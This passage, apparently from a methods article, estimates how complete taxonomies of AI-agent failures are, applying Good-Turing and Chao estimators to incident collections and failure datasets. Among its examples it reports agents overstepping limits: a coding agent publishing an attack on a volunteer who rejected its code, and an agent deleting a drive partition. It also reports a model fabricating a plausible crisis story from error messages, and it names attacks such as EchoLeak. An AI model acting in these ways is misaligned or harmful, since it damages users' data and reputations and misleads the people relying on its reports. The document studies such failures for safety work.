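Chao's formula needs little change. The team counts how many categories appear in exactly one case and how many appear in exactly two, and uses those numbers for f₁ and f₂. This version is called Chao2.

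The estimate of the chance of a new category is harder to adapt to incidents with more than one code. Suppose the 50 incidents now have 80 codes in total. Four categories still appear in only one incident each, but three of the four appear in the same incident.

| What the team estimates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New categories per future case | 4/50 | 0.08 |
| Share of future codes that are new | 4/80 | 5% |
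| Chance that the next case brings at least one new category | 2/50 | 4% |

Böhme's version for inputs with several species divides by the total number of codes, which gives the 5%. The 4% comes from counting the two incidents that contain a category that appears only once. The statisticians Ma and Chao devised this count, and Lee and Böhme (2025) recommend it in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*.

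Lee and Böhme use an imaginary computer program to show how the ordinary estimate can fail. After 99 test runs, four parts of the program have run exactly once, so the estimate is about 0.04. The hundredth run takes a rarely used route through about a thousand new parts, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Counting runs instead of parts raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.03. In their tests on real programs, counting runs had a median error one-fifth as large as the ordinary estimate's.

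However, it uses a fairly strict standard for coverage, because a case counts as new even if some of its codes are familiar. Under the more usual definition, one fitting category is enough. To match that definition, a team should count only incidents that share no codes with any other case. An incident like Replit's would not count if even one of its codes, such as the one for deletion, also appeared in another case.

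### Fugard and Potts's sample-size calculation

A team may also want to know in advance how many cases to collect. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, offer a calculation for interview studies. The researcher chooses the rarest theme worth finding, how many times it should appear and how likely the study should be to succeed. If a theme occurs in a proportion p of the population, the chance of seeing it at least twice in n interviews is:

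1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The two subtracted terms are the chances of never seeing the theme and of seeing it exactly once. For a theme that 10% of people would mention, 29 interviews give an 80% chance of seeing it at least twice. For a theme that 1% would mention, it takes 299 interviews.

Seeing a theme at least once takes fewer cases. In an example from Weller and colleagues, a theme with 20% prevalence has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 14 interviews. The reasoning is the same as for the upper limit when all cases fit, but here we start from the rate and calculate the number of cases.

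The calculation set off a long argument. According to *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori*, a prominent objection was that qualitative researchers often adjust their sample as they learn more, so they shouldn't fix its size at the start. In *(Mis)conceptualising themes*, Braun and Clarke (2016) objected that the calculation, much like saturation, treats themes as if they were diamonds scattered in the sand. But they accepted that the calculation might be of some use to researchers who apply a codebook and check that coders agree, as people who code incidents often do.

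A more practical problem is that nobody knows how common a failure is before finding it. Fugard and Potts let researchers choose a threshold instead, such as failures that make up at least 1% of incidents. That is reasonable, but the result applies to only one failure at a time. A team with 299 cases has an 80% chance of seeing any particular 1% failure at least twice. If there are ten such failures, the team will probably see one or more of them fewer than two times.

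The calculation also assumes that the interviews are a random sample from the population of interest. The upper limit and the Good-Turing estimate rely on the same assumption, but incident reports are far from a random sample.

### Reports that share a source

Incident reports come in clusters. One security company may publish 20 write-ups of similar attacks, or one popular coding agent may account for half of a month's complaints. Cases from the same source tend to resemble each other, so each extra one provides less information than an independent case would.

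Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 if they are no more alike than cases from different clusters to 1 if they are identical. Suppose a team has 300 reports, ten from each of 30 sources, and all of them fit the existing categories. If ρ is 0.3, the reports count as about 81 independent cases, and the upper limit on the share of future cases that need a new category is 3.6%, compared with 1% if all 300 were independent. If each source's ten reports describe the same failure, ρ is 1, the reports count as only 30 cases, and the limit is 9.5%.

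Counting duplicate reports as separate incidents can make the Good-Turing estimate fail even more badly. In the example with 50 incidents and 12 categories, suppose that each of the four incidents that were alone in their category had a second news report, which the team mistook for a separate event. No category would then appear exactly once. The estimated chance of a new category would fall from 8% to zero, and so would Chao's estimate of the number of missing categories.

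Fofana, Bazeley and Regnault (2020), in *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data*, argue that statistical methods for judging saturation either assume that interviews are independent or need more than 100 of them, and that neither is realistic for most qualitative research. Incident collections can be big enough, as Kumar and colleagues had 451 eligible records. Independence is still a problem, and adding reports from the same few sources would barely help.

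### Rare and severe failures

All these estimates count a trivial failure and a disastrous one equally. Weller and colleagues suggest that interviewers should often aim for the most salient items, the ones people mention most, instead of every item. When people listed everything they could think of, even ten interviews produced 95% of the most salient items.

That aim suits agent failures less well, because the rare ones may do the most damage. A new-category rate of 1% could be acceptable, but not if the 1% includes a failure that shuts down a hospital's computers.

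A team can calculate a separate upper limit for severe incidents, but it will usually have few of them. Suppose 12 of its 300 cases were severe and all 300 fit the taxonomy. The upper limit is about 1% for all incidents but 22% for severe ones. To bring the severe limit down to 5%, the team would need 59 severe incidents that all fit. It would be a mistake to wait for that many before planning for severe incidents that the taxonomy doesn't cover.

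### Software testing and changing populations

Software testers have used species estimates on a much larger scale. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program to see if it crashes. Böhme treated each input as an animal and each path through the tested program as a species. In one test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had come up only once. The Good-Turing estimate put the chance that the next input would find a new path at about seven in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of all the paths it could reach. Twelve hours later, the chance had fallen below one in a million and the estimated share had risen to 98%.

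The method assumes that the chance of finding each species stays roughly the same, and many fuzzers break this assumption. When an input reaches a new path, these fuzzers keep the input and try variations on it, which makes nearby paths easier to find. In the same test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 shortly before six hours had passed. It then rose sharply, and after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392.

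Böhme found that this bias faded as discoveries became rarer, so a longer test gave better estimates. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, later found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn from their results. A tester who relied on them might need to run a test many times longer than they suggest. Böhme and colleagues therefore devised new estimators that allow for how this learning changes the chances of discovery.

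Lee and Böhme found that the ordinary estimate is too high, but they were mainly correcting for a different problem, in which new parts of a program turn up together in one run. An incident collection could have both problems. Several new codes in the same case would push the estimate up, while a changing population would push it down, and the two errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

Another proposal is to trust the estimates only after the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this idea by comparing fuzzers that learn from their results with ones that don't, and by using artificial programs whose amount of reachable code is known. No one can run the second check on agent incidents, because there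 is no complete list of failures to compare with.

Agents also present a harder problem than fuzzing. A fuzzer changes how it searches, but the program it is testing stays the same, so discoveries eventually slow down. Companies, however, keep releasing agents that can fail in ways that were previously impossible. Suppose 300 incidents involving coding agents all fit a taxonomy, giving an upper limit of 1% on the rate of incidents that need a new category. If computer-use agents then cause half of next year's incidents, and a fifth of those don't fit, the rate will be at least 10%. The 1% limit would still be correct for coding agents, but it wouldn't apply to next year's incidents as a whole.

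Böhme describes a similar problem in ecology. Madagascar has many species that live nowhere else, so a survey of the world's rainforests that left it out would miss them, no matter how many animals it counted elsewhere. A team can at least avoid hiding such a gap by calculating a separate rate for each surface, such as web pages, graphical screens and tool connections, and reporting the dates of the incidents used to calculate it.

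Böhme also suggests checking predictions against later results while testing is still under way. The team with 50 incidents and an estimated rate of 8% would expect about four non-matches in the next 50 cases. If the true rate were 8%, there would be ten or more non-matches less than 1% of the time, so finding that many would be a good reason to look for a new product or a new kind of attack among the recent cases.

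## Coding further incidents from public repositories and production records

Few researchers who build agent taxonomies have later used them to classify incidents that they did not draw on when building them. Wang and colleagues did this with 23 incidents, and all of them fit. Kumar and colleagues classified a much larger collection using OWASP's list, which other people had written. The operator of a personal-assistant agent has also classified the agent's failures as they came to light. Every case in all three efforts ended up with a category, but for quite different reasons.

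### Incidents that a search had passed over

Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. To find records about agents, they searched for the names of 98 agent products, the collections' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in titles, which gave 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked each candidate against the news reports behind it, keeping 695 incidents and excluding 255 records. They excluded just over half of these 255 because they did not concern a real, deployed agent.

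Two of the researchers then described what had gone wrong in 200 of these incidents, chosen at random, and grouped the descriptions into types. They revised the types over more than 16 rounds, recoding the 200 incidents after each revision, and ended with 12 types.

To check completeness, Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found that 23 described eligible incidents. All 23 fit an existing type, and the researchers concluded that the taxonomy was saturated.

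For 23 cases, the formula for samples in which every case fits the taxonomy gives an upper limit of about 12% on the share of incidents that need a new category. The true share may be much lower, but the sample is too small to rule out one in eight.

In a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 were eligible, so about 228 of all 2,775 passed-over records probably are. That means the search found roughly three-quarters of the eligible incidents in the two collections. Even at the upper limit of 12%, only about 28 of the 228 would need a new type, or 3% of all eligible incidents in the collections. The 12 types therefore probably cover the two collections as they stood in June 2026. For later incidents, the upper limit is still 12%, and it applies only if those incidents resemble the 23.

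In one way, the 23 incidents are a harder test than a random sample of the 695. The search missed them because they involved unlisted products, carried no "agentic" tag and had neither keyword in the title, so they may be less typical of agent incidents. But they come from the same collections and years of news coverage, and the same team judged whether they fit.

The study could also have provided a much larger test. The researchers developed the types from 200 incidents, then applied the finished codebook to all 695, including 495 that were not part of the initial coding. The number of types stayed at 12. If all 495 had fit well, the upper limit would be 0.6%. However, Wang and colleagues don't report how many of them fit only loosely, or whether coders could mark an incident as fitting none of the types.

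Coders assigned 1,142 codes to the 695 incidents, or about 1.6 each, and an incident counted as fitting the taxonomy if it received at least one code. The most common type, "boundary violation", applies whenever an agent reaches further or does more than the user asked, and coders applied it to 261 incidents. In one, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In another, a coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Both agents exceeded the request, but the type is so broad that many new kinds of incident would fit it without anyone noticing that they were new.

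### Low and high autonomy

Wang and colleagues also coded how independently each agent acted. In 453 incidents, which they call low autonomy, the user was involved in every contribution the agent made. In the other 242, the agent took the lead. All 12 types occur at both levels, although some are much more common at one than the other.

| Type of failure | Low-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
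|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Insufficient control | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| No timely intervention | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Wang and colleagues call this result "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents". They wrote the definitions using incidents from both levels, so the definitions naturally suit both. The result therefore doesn't show that the taxonomy will still work for more autonomous agents.

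A proper test would build the types from the 453 low-autonomy incidents alone and then code the 242 high-autonomy incidents. If all 242 fit, the upper limit would be about 1.2%. The table gives some reason to doubt that they would all fit. A random 200 of the low-autonomy incidents would contain only two or three cases of "no timely intervention", and a team could easily merge those into another type. The team would then have no specific label for a failure found in more than a fifth of the high-autonomy incidents.

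The finding does support the claim that existing labels can stretch to cover new behaviour. The type "no effective repair" includes a low-autonomy case in which Microsoft Copilot falsely portrayed a German journalist as a criminal, and the false portrayal reappeared three days after its removal. It also includes a high-autonomy case in which Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. These cases would need quite different safeguards, so a type that still fits newer agents may not help much in designing tests for those agents.

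The comparison also confounds autonomy with the date of the incident. The incidents, some of which involve smart speakers or Tesla's Autopilot, run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years. The high-autonomy band also groups agents that wait for approval of their plans with agents that report only when they have finished.

Wang and colleagues think that agents acting for parties with conflicting interests will probably need a new type. A person dealing with such an agent might not know whose interests it was serving. None of the 695 incidents involved such an agent, so recoding them could not have exposed the gap.

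### OWASP's categories in the Agent Incident Registry

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched a wider range of sources, 17 kinds in all, including security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations. They found 602 candidate incidents. Merging duplicates left 487 records, with disclosure dates from 2022 to early September 2026. Only 184 involve harm to a real party. Most of the rest are demonstrated vulnerabilities, so testing a taxonomy on the registry mainly checks whether it covers what researchers have shown to be possible.

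The minimum-evidence rules that link these records to OWASP's categories mostly use fields already in the registry, such as how an event began, and draw on titles or notes for information missing from those fields. According to Enkrypt AI's site, a curator reviews the classifications made by a rule engine, and every override has a written reason. Where the curator had already assigned OWASP categories, the rules added to them without replacing any.

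| Where a record's OWASP categories came from | Records |
|---|---|
| At least one earlier label from the curator | 271 |
| Rules alone | 175 |
| A written override | 5 |
| Total with at least one category | 451 |

The other 36 records, or 7.4% of the registry, are the ones that Kumar and colleagues ruled out of scope.

The 451 cases were neither independent nor unseen when the rules were prepared, so they can't support the 0.7% upper limit on the new-category rate that would otherwise follow. Kumar and colleagues wrote the rules for this registry and could override the result for any record. They had no independent coders, and they acknowledge that "coverage is not independent validation". They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products.

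Allowing more than one code per record also makes a record more likely to fit the taxonomy. The 451 records have 964 codes, about 2.1 each, and 350 records have more than one. The sources overlap heavily, and ten websites were the first source for 170 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted.

Some of the records also helped shape the list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain that OWASP designed its entries in response to risks agents had already shown. Their examples include Replit and EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both are in the registry and, as expected, both fit the list. Records from 2026, after the list's release, would be a fairer test, but Kumar and colleagues don't report coverage for them separately.

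The registry's own scheme for how events begin has eight families, including "other", which holds 113 of the 487 records (23%). OWASP's list has full coverage of the same collection. This contrast shows how different the result can look when coders have a category for cases that don't fit. It doesn't show that OWASP's categories are wrong, because the two schemes classify different things.

### Failures without an attacker

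The registry contains 92 failures that no adversary triggered. A security list can accommodate them because at least four of the rules don't require an attacker.

The rules for tool misuse and rogue agents, both relevant to the Replit case, do the most to ensure coverage because one covers harm an agent causes with a tool while acting within its authority, and the other covers such harm when it acts outside its authority. The rule for cascading failures applies when a fault spreads beyond its origin, for example from one workflow to another. The rule for exploitation of human trust applies when a person relies too much on incorrect or deceptive output and then takes the consequential action. This rule is broader than its name, since a user who believes output that is wrong but not deceptive has not obviously been exploited. A team using only OWASP's category names might well leave some of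 the same records unclassified.

It is also uncertain whether all 92 failures without an attacker have an OWASP category. The registry's totals imply that 44 of them involve physical systems without generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles. The 36 out-of-scope records are mainly perception and planning failures in such systems. If all 36 are among the 92, only 56 of the 92 (61%) have an OWASP category.

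Excluding those records is reasonable because OWASP wrote its list for software agents. But the finding that every in-scope record has a category is then much weaker evidence of coverage for accidents than for attacks, and a company that runs delivery robots could not rely on it at all.

### Silent failures in one production system

News reports and security advisories rarely show what happened inside a system. The operator of a personal-assistant agent could see much more. The agent has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs, and over eight weeks the operator wrote full post-mortems of 22 silent failures (failures during which the system's own indicators stayed normal).

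The operator, working with an AI collaborator, sorted the failures into five classes by mechanism:

1. quirks of the computing environment
2. mistaken design assumptions
3. error messages that got lost or lost their meaning on the way to a person
4. fabrication, in which a language model turns an error into a plausible story
5. missed operational steps and blind spots in diagnosis

In one case of fabrication, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error messages went to a language model in place of the notes it was meant to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system delivered the analysis to the user in a routine digest.

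The last nine of the 22 incidents added no class, which is compatible with new classes appearing in up to about 28% of incidents. That limit holds only if the number of cases was fixed in advance. If the nine are simply all the incidents since the last new class, the number of new classes among them had to be zero. The nine incidents also come from a single system, and nobody coded them independently.

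There are only five classes, and some are very broad. The fifth contains eight incidents. In one, a job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. In another, the agent wrote notes into a file that happened to control its replies, and the user received no answers for 13 hours. A category that covers both seems hard for a test designer to use.

The forgotten job is also hard to place in OWASP's list. Kumar and colleagues word all ten rules so that something has to happen, such as an attack, a harmful action or the spread of a fault. An agent that wrongly does nothing meets none of them. Wang and colleagues' "limited visibility" might cover the case, since the user could not tell what the agent had done.

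An incident can belong to a familiar broad class and still differ in detail from anything the operator's checks were designed to detect. The system had 827 automated governance checks by the end of the study. Partway through, the operator reviewed whether the checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. They would not have fully caught any of the 15, and 12 involved a kind of problem that no check addressed.

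### Comparing the three designs

| | Wang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Personal-assistant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 12 types of failure between agents and people | 10 security risks | 5 causes of silent failure |
| Cases in the test | 23 | 451 | 9 |
| Evidence for each case | Mostly news reports | Public disclosures with a supporting quotation | Full post-mortems |
| Upper limit if the cases were independent and new | 12% | 0.7% | 28% |

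The lowest limit is the least trustworthy because Kumar and colleagues, who have by far the most cases, fitted their rules to those cases. Their result shows only that OWASP's list can index a large and varied collection, not how often new incidents will need a new category. The mapping is still valuable for finding similar incidents, which is the use they recommend.

Wang and colleagues come closest to such an estimate, because they drew a random sample from records that had not shaped their types. A larger sample would improve the estimate with little extra work. If they screened the other 2,495 passed-over records and the roughly 205 further eligible incidents all fit their types, the upper limit would fall from 12% to about 1.3%.

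The personal-assistant study is too small to give a useful rate, but it has the best evidence about causes. The operator had full logs and could trace a wrong digest back to one malformed character. A taxonomy of causes needs that kind of detail, and a news story would probably have reported only that the digest was wrong.

The taxonomies classify different things, and a case that fits one could easily fall outside another, as the forgotten job does. Adding the three counts together and reporting that all 483 cases fit would therefore be a mistake.

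### Failures that nobody has noticed

The operator could write a post-mortem only after noticing a failure. The longest silent failure was a backup that failed for 60 days, longer than the eight-week study. Suppose that failures begin evenly over the study's 56 days. Then 96% of failures that take two days to surface would be noticed before the study ends, compared with half of those that take 28 days and none of those that take 60. The types of failure that are hardest to notice are therefore the most likely to be missing from both the taxonomy and any later cases used to test it.

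Collecting more cases of the same kind would not solve this, because the Good-Turing estimate can account for categories that are rare in a sample but not for those that cannot enter it. In the backup failure, for example, the permissions block that stopped the backup also stopped the diagnostic tools used to search for the cause. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

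Larger collections of production incidents have the same limitation. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) derives 23 failure modes from 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing its health checks. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. But the collection includes only incidents that had a documented root cause and that either had effects users saw or triggered an alert to an on-call engineer. Paul and Nandy also did not test the failure modes on further incidents.

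Even Wang and colleagues' "failure goes undetected" type contains only failures that someone eventually detected. Its 152 incidents include a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government with invented references. An academic outside the firm spotted them after publication. If nobody had checked the references, the incident would not be in the taxonomy.

People often notice failures that automatic monitoring misses. In the personal-assistant system, people discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output and noticing that something was wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite a similar but weaker pattern in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. If nobody reads an agent's output closely, it could keep failing for a long time in a way the taxonomy doesn't list.

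Public collections also miss incidents that people have noticed. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in their titles, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both. Ecologists estimate population sizes from this kind of overlap. If incidents entered the two collections independently, there would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, such incidents, while the collections together hold 30. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small and the same incident may have "agent" in one title but not the other. The collections also draw on much of the same news, which would make the true total higher than the estimate.

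A taxonomy can be called complete only for the kinds of failure that its sources can record. Testing it on a new kind of source would be more informative than adding another few hundred news stories. Sidhu and colleagues note that, unlike mature high-risk industries, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed a framework that could provide a new source. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong.

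## Freezing a taxonomy and coding failures from a later period or another source

A hold-out set is a group of cases that a team leaves aside while building a taxonomy and codes only after freezing it. Without the freeze, the team could edit its definitions to make almost any awkward case fit. The cases can come from a later period than the original ones or from a different kind of source.

Later cases from the same source show whether the taxonomy still covers failures as agents change. Suppose a team builds its categories from news stories published up to 2025 and then codes news stories from 2026. A case that doesn't fit probably involves something agents have only recently started doing. Cases from another source show what the original source left out. If the team instead coded developers' bug reports from the same years as the original stories, it might find failures that had been common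 all along but that journalists hadn't considered newsworthy. A taxonomy can pass either test and fail the other. A team that changes the period and the source together will struggle to explain why a case doesn't fit.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small example of a mismatch between sources. A project to annotate experimental agent runs began with a taxonomy that lacked the most common failure modes in the project's own traces. Nothing suggests that these failures were new, and published taxonomies had related categories. The project developed the third version of its taxonomy from those traces, separating failures along more dimensions.

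### From research papers to GitHub

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extracted 397 records of agent failures from research papers available by mid-2025 and grouped them by mechanism into a draft codebook. They then tried the draft on 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The episodes came from 467 fault reports and proposed code changes in 229 projects.

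A single GitHub report can describe several faults, so a language model that had not seen the taxonomy split each report into steps with one fault each. Li and colleagues checked the splits by hand. When episodes didn't fit the draft taxonomy, they added a type only if the same mechanism kept recurring. They recoded the existing records after changing the codebook, and finally froze it at 65 types in 16 families.

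Coders also record who or what was responsible, the stage at which the failure began, and which of the agent's capabilities it involved. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a failed tool call. If the agent made up an argument for the tool, the type is "tool misuse". If the request was valid but the service was down, the type is "external API/tool failure". If the tool returned a malformed response and the agent neglected to check it, responsibility may be mixed.

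A second person independently coded 150 of the GitHub episodes and 80 of the literature records. Kappa for the failure type was 0.65 for GitHub and 0.72 for the literature. With 65 types, coders would rarely agree by chance, so a kappa of 0.65 means the two coders chose different types for roughly three in ten GitHub episodes. The boundaries between types are uncertain enough that a coder could assign a new kind of failure to a similar existing type without noticing that it was new.

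### Types that only GitHub supplied

Li and colleagues don't report what share of the GitHub episodes didn't fit a codebook based on papers alone, which would have been a very useful figure. They also don't say how many types the GitHub evidence added, but their counts for individual types give a clue. "Input formatting failure" has 65 GitHub episodes, 5.4% of the GitHub total, and no literature records, so it almost certainly came from GitHub. Unless coders could have fitted those episodes into a broader type, at least 5.4% of the GitHub episodes needed a category that the papers had not supplied.

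The true share could well be higher. Only recurring mechanisms were given their own type, so one-off mechanisms had to be coded elsewhere. The codebook has general codes for failures whose source is clear but whose mechanism isn't. The general code for external causes contains 77 GitHub episodes (6.4%) but only two literature records (0.5%). Many of these reports probably just lacked detail, but an unusual mechanism could easily be coded there too and go unnoticed.

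Even where both sources use the same types, they use them in very different proportions.

| Failure type | Literature records | GitHub episodes |
|---|---|---|
| External API/tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Tool misuse | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Input formatting | 0% | 5.4% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Misinterpreted perception | 8.6% | 1.0% |

About 77% of the GitHub episodes arose while the agent was carrying out its task, compared with 31% of the literature records. The gap barely changed when Li and colleagues left out the ten largest GitHub projects. They caution that the gap doesn't show which failures are more common in deployed agents, because developers report what they can see breaking, while researchers choose what to study. A hold-out set of papers will therefore test a taxonomy's coverage of planning and reasoning failures much more thoroughly than its coverage of broken tools.

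### Papers from July 2025 to September 2026

After freezing their taxonomy, Li and colleagues tested it on failures reported in later papers. They repeated their original literature search for July 2025 to 24 September 2026 with the same eligibility rules. Twelve studies qualified and yielded 69 failure records, 68 of which fit an existing type.

The exception concerned "context collapse", which usually means that an agent loses details as it rewrites its accumulated notes into a shorter summary. Li and colleagues regard it as a candidate for a new type, but it needed no new family, stage or capability, since their rules already assign loss of context to the agent's learning capability. Under the rule they used for GitHub, context collapse would have to recur before it became a separate type.

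One non-match in 69 records is a new-category rate of 1.4%. The 95% upper limit is about 7% if the records are independent, but records from the same paper share authors, agents and vocabulary. In the worst case, each paper counts as a single observation, which gives one non-match in 12 papers.

| Level of the taxonomy | Non-matches | Upper limit with 69 independent records | Upper limit with 12 independent papers |
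|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 1 | 7% | 34% |
| Families | 0 | 4% | 22% |

The 34% limit is probably too pessimistic for individual failures, because a paper rarely lists the same failure twice and its records should be more varied than ten complaints about one product. But 34% is the right limit for the share of later papers that describe at least one failure the taxonomy doesn't cover, which is useful to someone who keeps the taxonomy up to date by reading new research.

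The limits also depend on the assumption that every type in the codebook is specific, but the 65 types include the general codes. Li and colleagues don't say how many of the 68 matching records received only a general code.

A more serious limitation is that these failures were taken from papers rather than from new incidents in the field. The dates are those of the papers, and the agents studied can be much older. For example, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) analysed customer-service runs by an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A set of papers from 2025 and 2026 may therefore contain few failures by the agents people were using in 2026. Researchers also tend to describe failures in terms from earlier papers, which makes their records more likely to fit a codebook based on those papers.

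Li and colleagues accept that the result supports coverage of later studies but does not establish saturation in future settings. A sample of GitHub reports opened after the taxonomy was frozen would be a harder test. Three-quarters of the original records came from GitHub, and its reports are closer than papers to what happens when people run agents. Like the test on papers, this test would keep the source constant while changing the period.

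### A frozen taxonomy applied to other datasets

Barke and colleagues tested their taxonomy on trajectories from other researchers' datasets. They had developed it from three settings with 125 failed trajectories in all: simulated customer service for a shop, diagnosis of faults in cloud services, and open-ended web and file tasks. For each trajectory, annotators looked for the critical failure, the first one from which the agent never recovered. They sorted failures into categories until new trajectories showed no new kinds of failure, and then froze the definitions of the resulting nine categories.

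The hold-out set had 45 trajectories, five from each of nine task domains in MAST's published dataset and Who&When, a published collection of failed multi-agent runs. Barke and colleagues present the set as a check that the categories transfer to other settings, but they don't state how many trajectories failed to fit. The shares they publish for the nine categories add up to only 44 of the 45. The missing trajectory could be one that fit no category, or the table could contain a mistake. The upper limit on the new-category rate is about 10% if that trajectory didn't fit and about 6% if all 45 did.

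The hold-out set also differed less from the earlier data than it first appears. Ten of its 45 trajectories came from Who&When, which had already supplied all 44 trajectories for the web and file tasks. Two categories, misreading a tool's output and departing from instructions or a plan (whether by doing too little or too much), account for 30 of the 45. Both are so broad that a new failure would be unlikely to fall outside them.

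A category that seems unnecessary may be worth keeping. One of the taxonomy's nine categories covers invalid tool calls, such as a call with a missing argument, although none of the critical failures in the three original settings was of this kind. The category was presumably included because annotators also recorded failures from which the agent recovered. In the hold-out set, an invalid call was the critical failure in one trajectory. If Barke and colleagues had kept only the categories with a critical failure from the original settings, that trajectory would have needed a new category.

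### GitHub failures outside MAST

Li and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with MAST, the list of 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems. They looked for a MAST counterpart for each of their 65 types and found that 63% of the GitHub episodes belonged to types without one. They then inspected 50 episodes directly and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them (78%).

The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 episodes, but this is weaker support than it sounds because both put most episodes outside MAST and would often agree by chance. If the mapping also excluded about 63% of these 50 episodes, chance agreement would be 57%, and kappa would be only about 0.34. It seems safe to conclude that most of the GitHub episodes fall outside MAST, but it is much less certain which ones do.

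MAST's narrower purpose explains much of this. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the 14 modes from 150 traces of five multi-agent systems working on programming and mathematics problems. They explicitly don't claim to cover every failure. Their modes describe things agents do, such as repeating a step, withholding information or stopping too early, so they don't include an outage at an external service. Li and colleagues attribute 568 of the 1,196 GitHub episodes to external causes.

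One could reasonably rule those 568 episodes out of scope. But about 753 episodes have no MAST counterpart, so even if all 568 were among them, about 185 would remain, or 29% of the 628 episodes in which the agent was at least partly responsible. The difference in scope could therefore account for much of the 63%, but not all of it. Tool misuse is an obvious candidate for the rest, because it is the agent's own failure and has 178 GitHub episodes, yet no MAST mode is specifically about calling tools.

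MAST makes finer distinctions among failures between agents, with six modes for misalignment, including ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. In one trace, a supervisor agent kept trying to log in to a phone app with an email address. The app's agent had instructions showing that the username should be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. Cemri and colleagues code this as information withholding. Someone who saw only the rejected login might code it as tool misuse and try to fix the wrong agent.

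Li and colleagues acknowledge that MAST is more detailed on coordination and that a broader scope does not prove greater accuracy. Measuring which distinctions their taxonomy loses would require coding MAST's traces under its 65 types and counting how often different MAST modes fall under the same type. This could happen often even if every trace fit one of the types.

### How the result for MAST changes with the source

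Four of Barke and colleagues' nine categories have no counterpart in MAST: invalid tool calls, requests that no available tool can carry out, blocks by safety policies or websites, and system failures. Researchers can therefore see how often failures from different sources fall outside MAST.

| Source of the failures | Number | No counterpart in MAST | Who assigned the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
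| MAST's own traces | 1,022 | 7.6% | An automated judge |
| Simulated customer service | 39 | 8% | People |
| Diagnosis of cloud-service faults | 42 | 14% | People |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 44 | 30% | People |
| GitHub episodes | 1,196 | 63% | People and a language model |

The first four percentages use Barke and colleagues' categories and the last uses those of Li and colleagues, so the table compares them only roughly. The first four may also be too low, because some of the remaining categories only partly match MAST. The automated judge also makes mistakes, though human labels give similar results. Of the 45 hold-out trajectories, 35 of which came from MAST's data, three (7%) had a critical failure with no counterpart in MAST.

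Still, the range from 8% to 63% is too wide for differences in coding alone to explain. MAST fits its own traces well, as expected. The web and file tasks send agents to sites that require a login or block automated visitors, and GitHub users often ask for help because an external service has stopped working. A single coverage figure for MAST would mean little unless readers knew where the failures came from.

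Cemri and colleagues tested the finished taxonomy, MAST, on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems they had not used to develop it. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79, which Cemri and colleagues took as evidence that MAST captures failures in new systems without modification. But kappa measures how well annotators agree and doesn't show how many failures had no suitable mode.

Magentic-One also produced the 44 web and file trajectories in the table. In 13 of them, people assigned the critical failure to a category that MAST lacks, and in nine of those, a safety policy or website had blocked the system. These runs may not be the same ones that Cemri and colleagues used. MAST also allows several modes per trace, so a run that ended at a blocked website could still count as covered because of an earlier mistake. Even so, high agreement could easily coexist with a sizeable gap in coverage.

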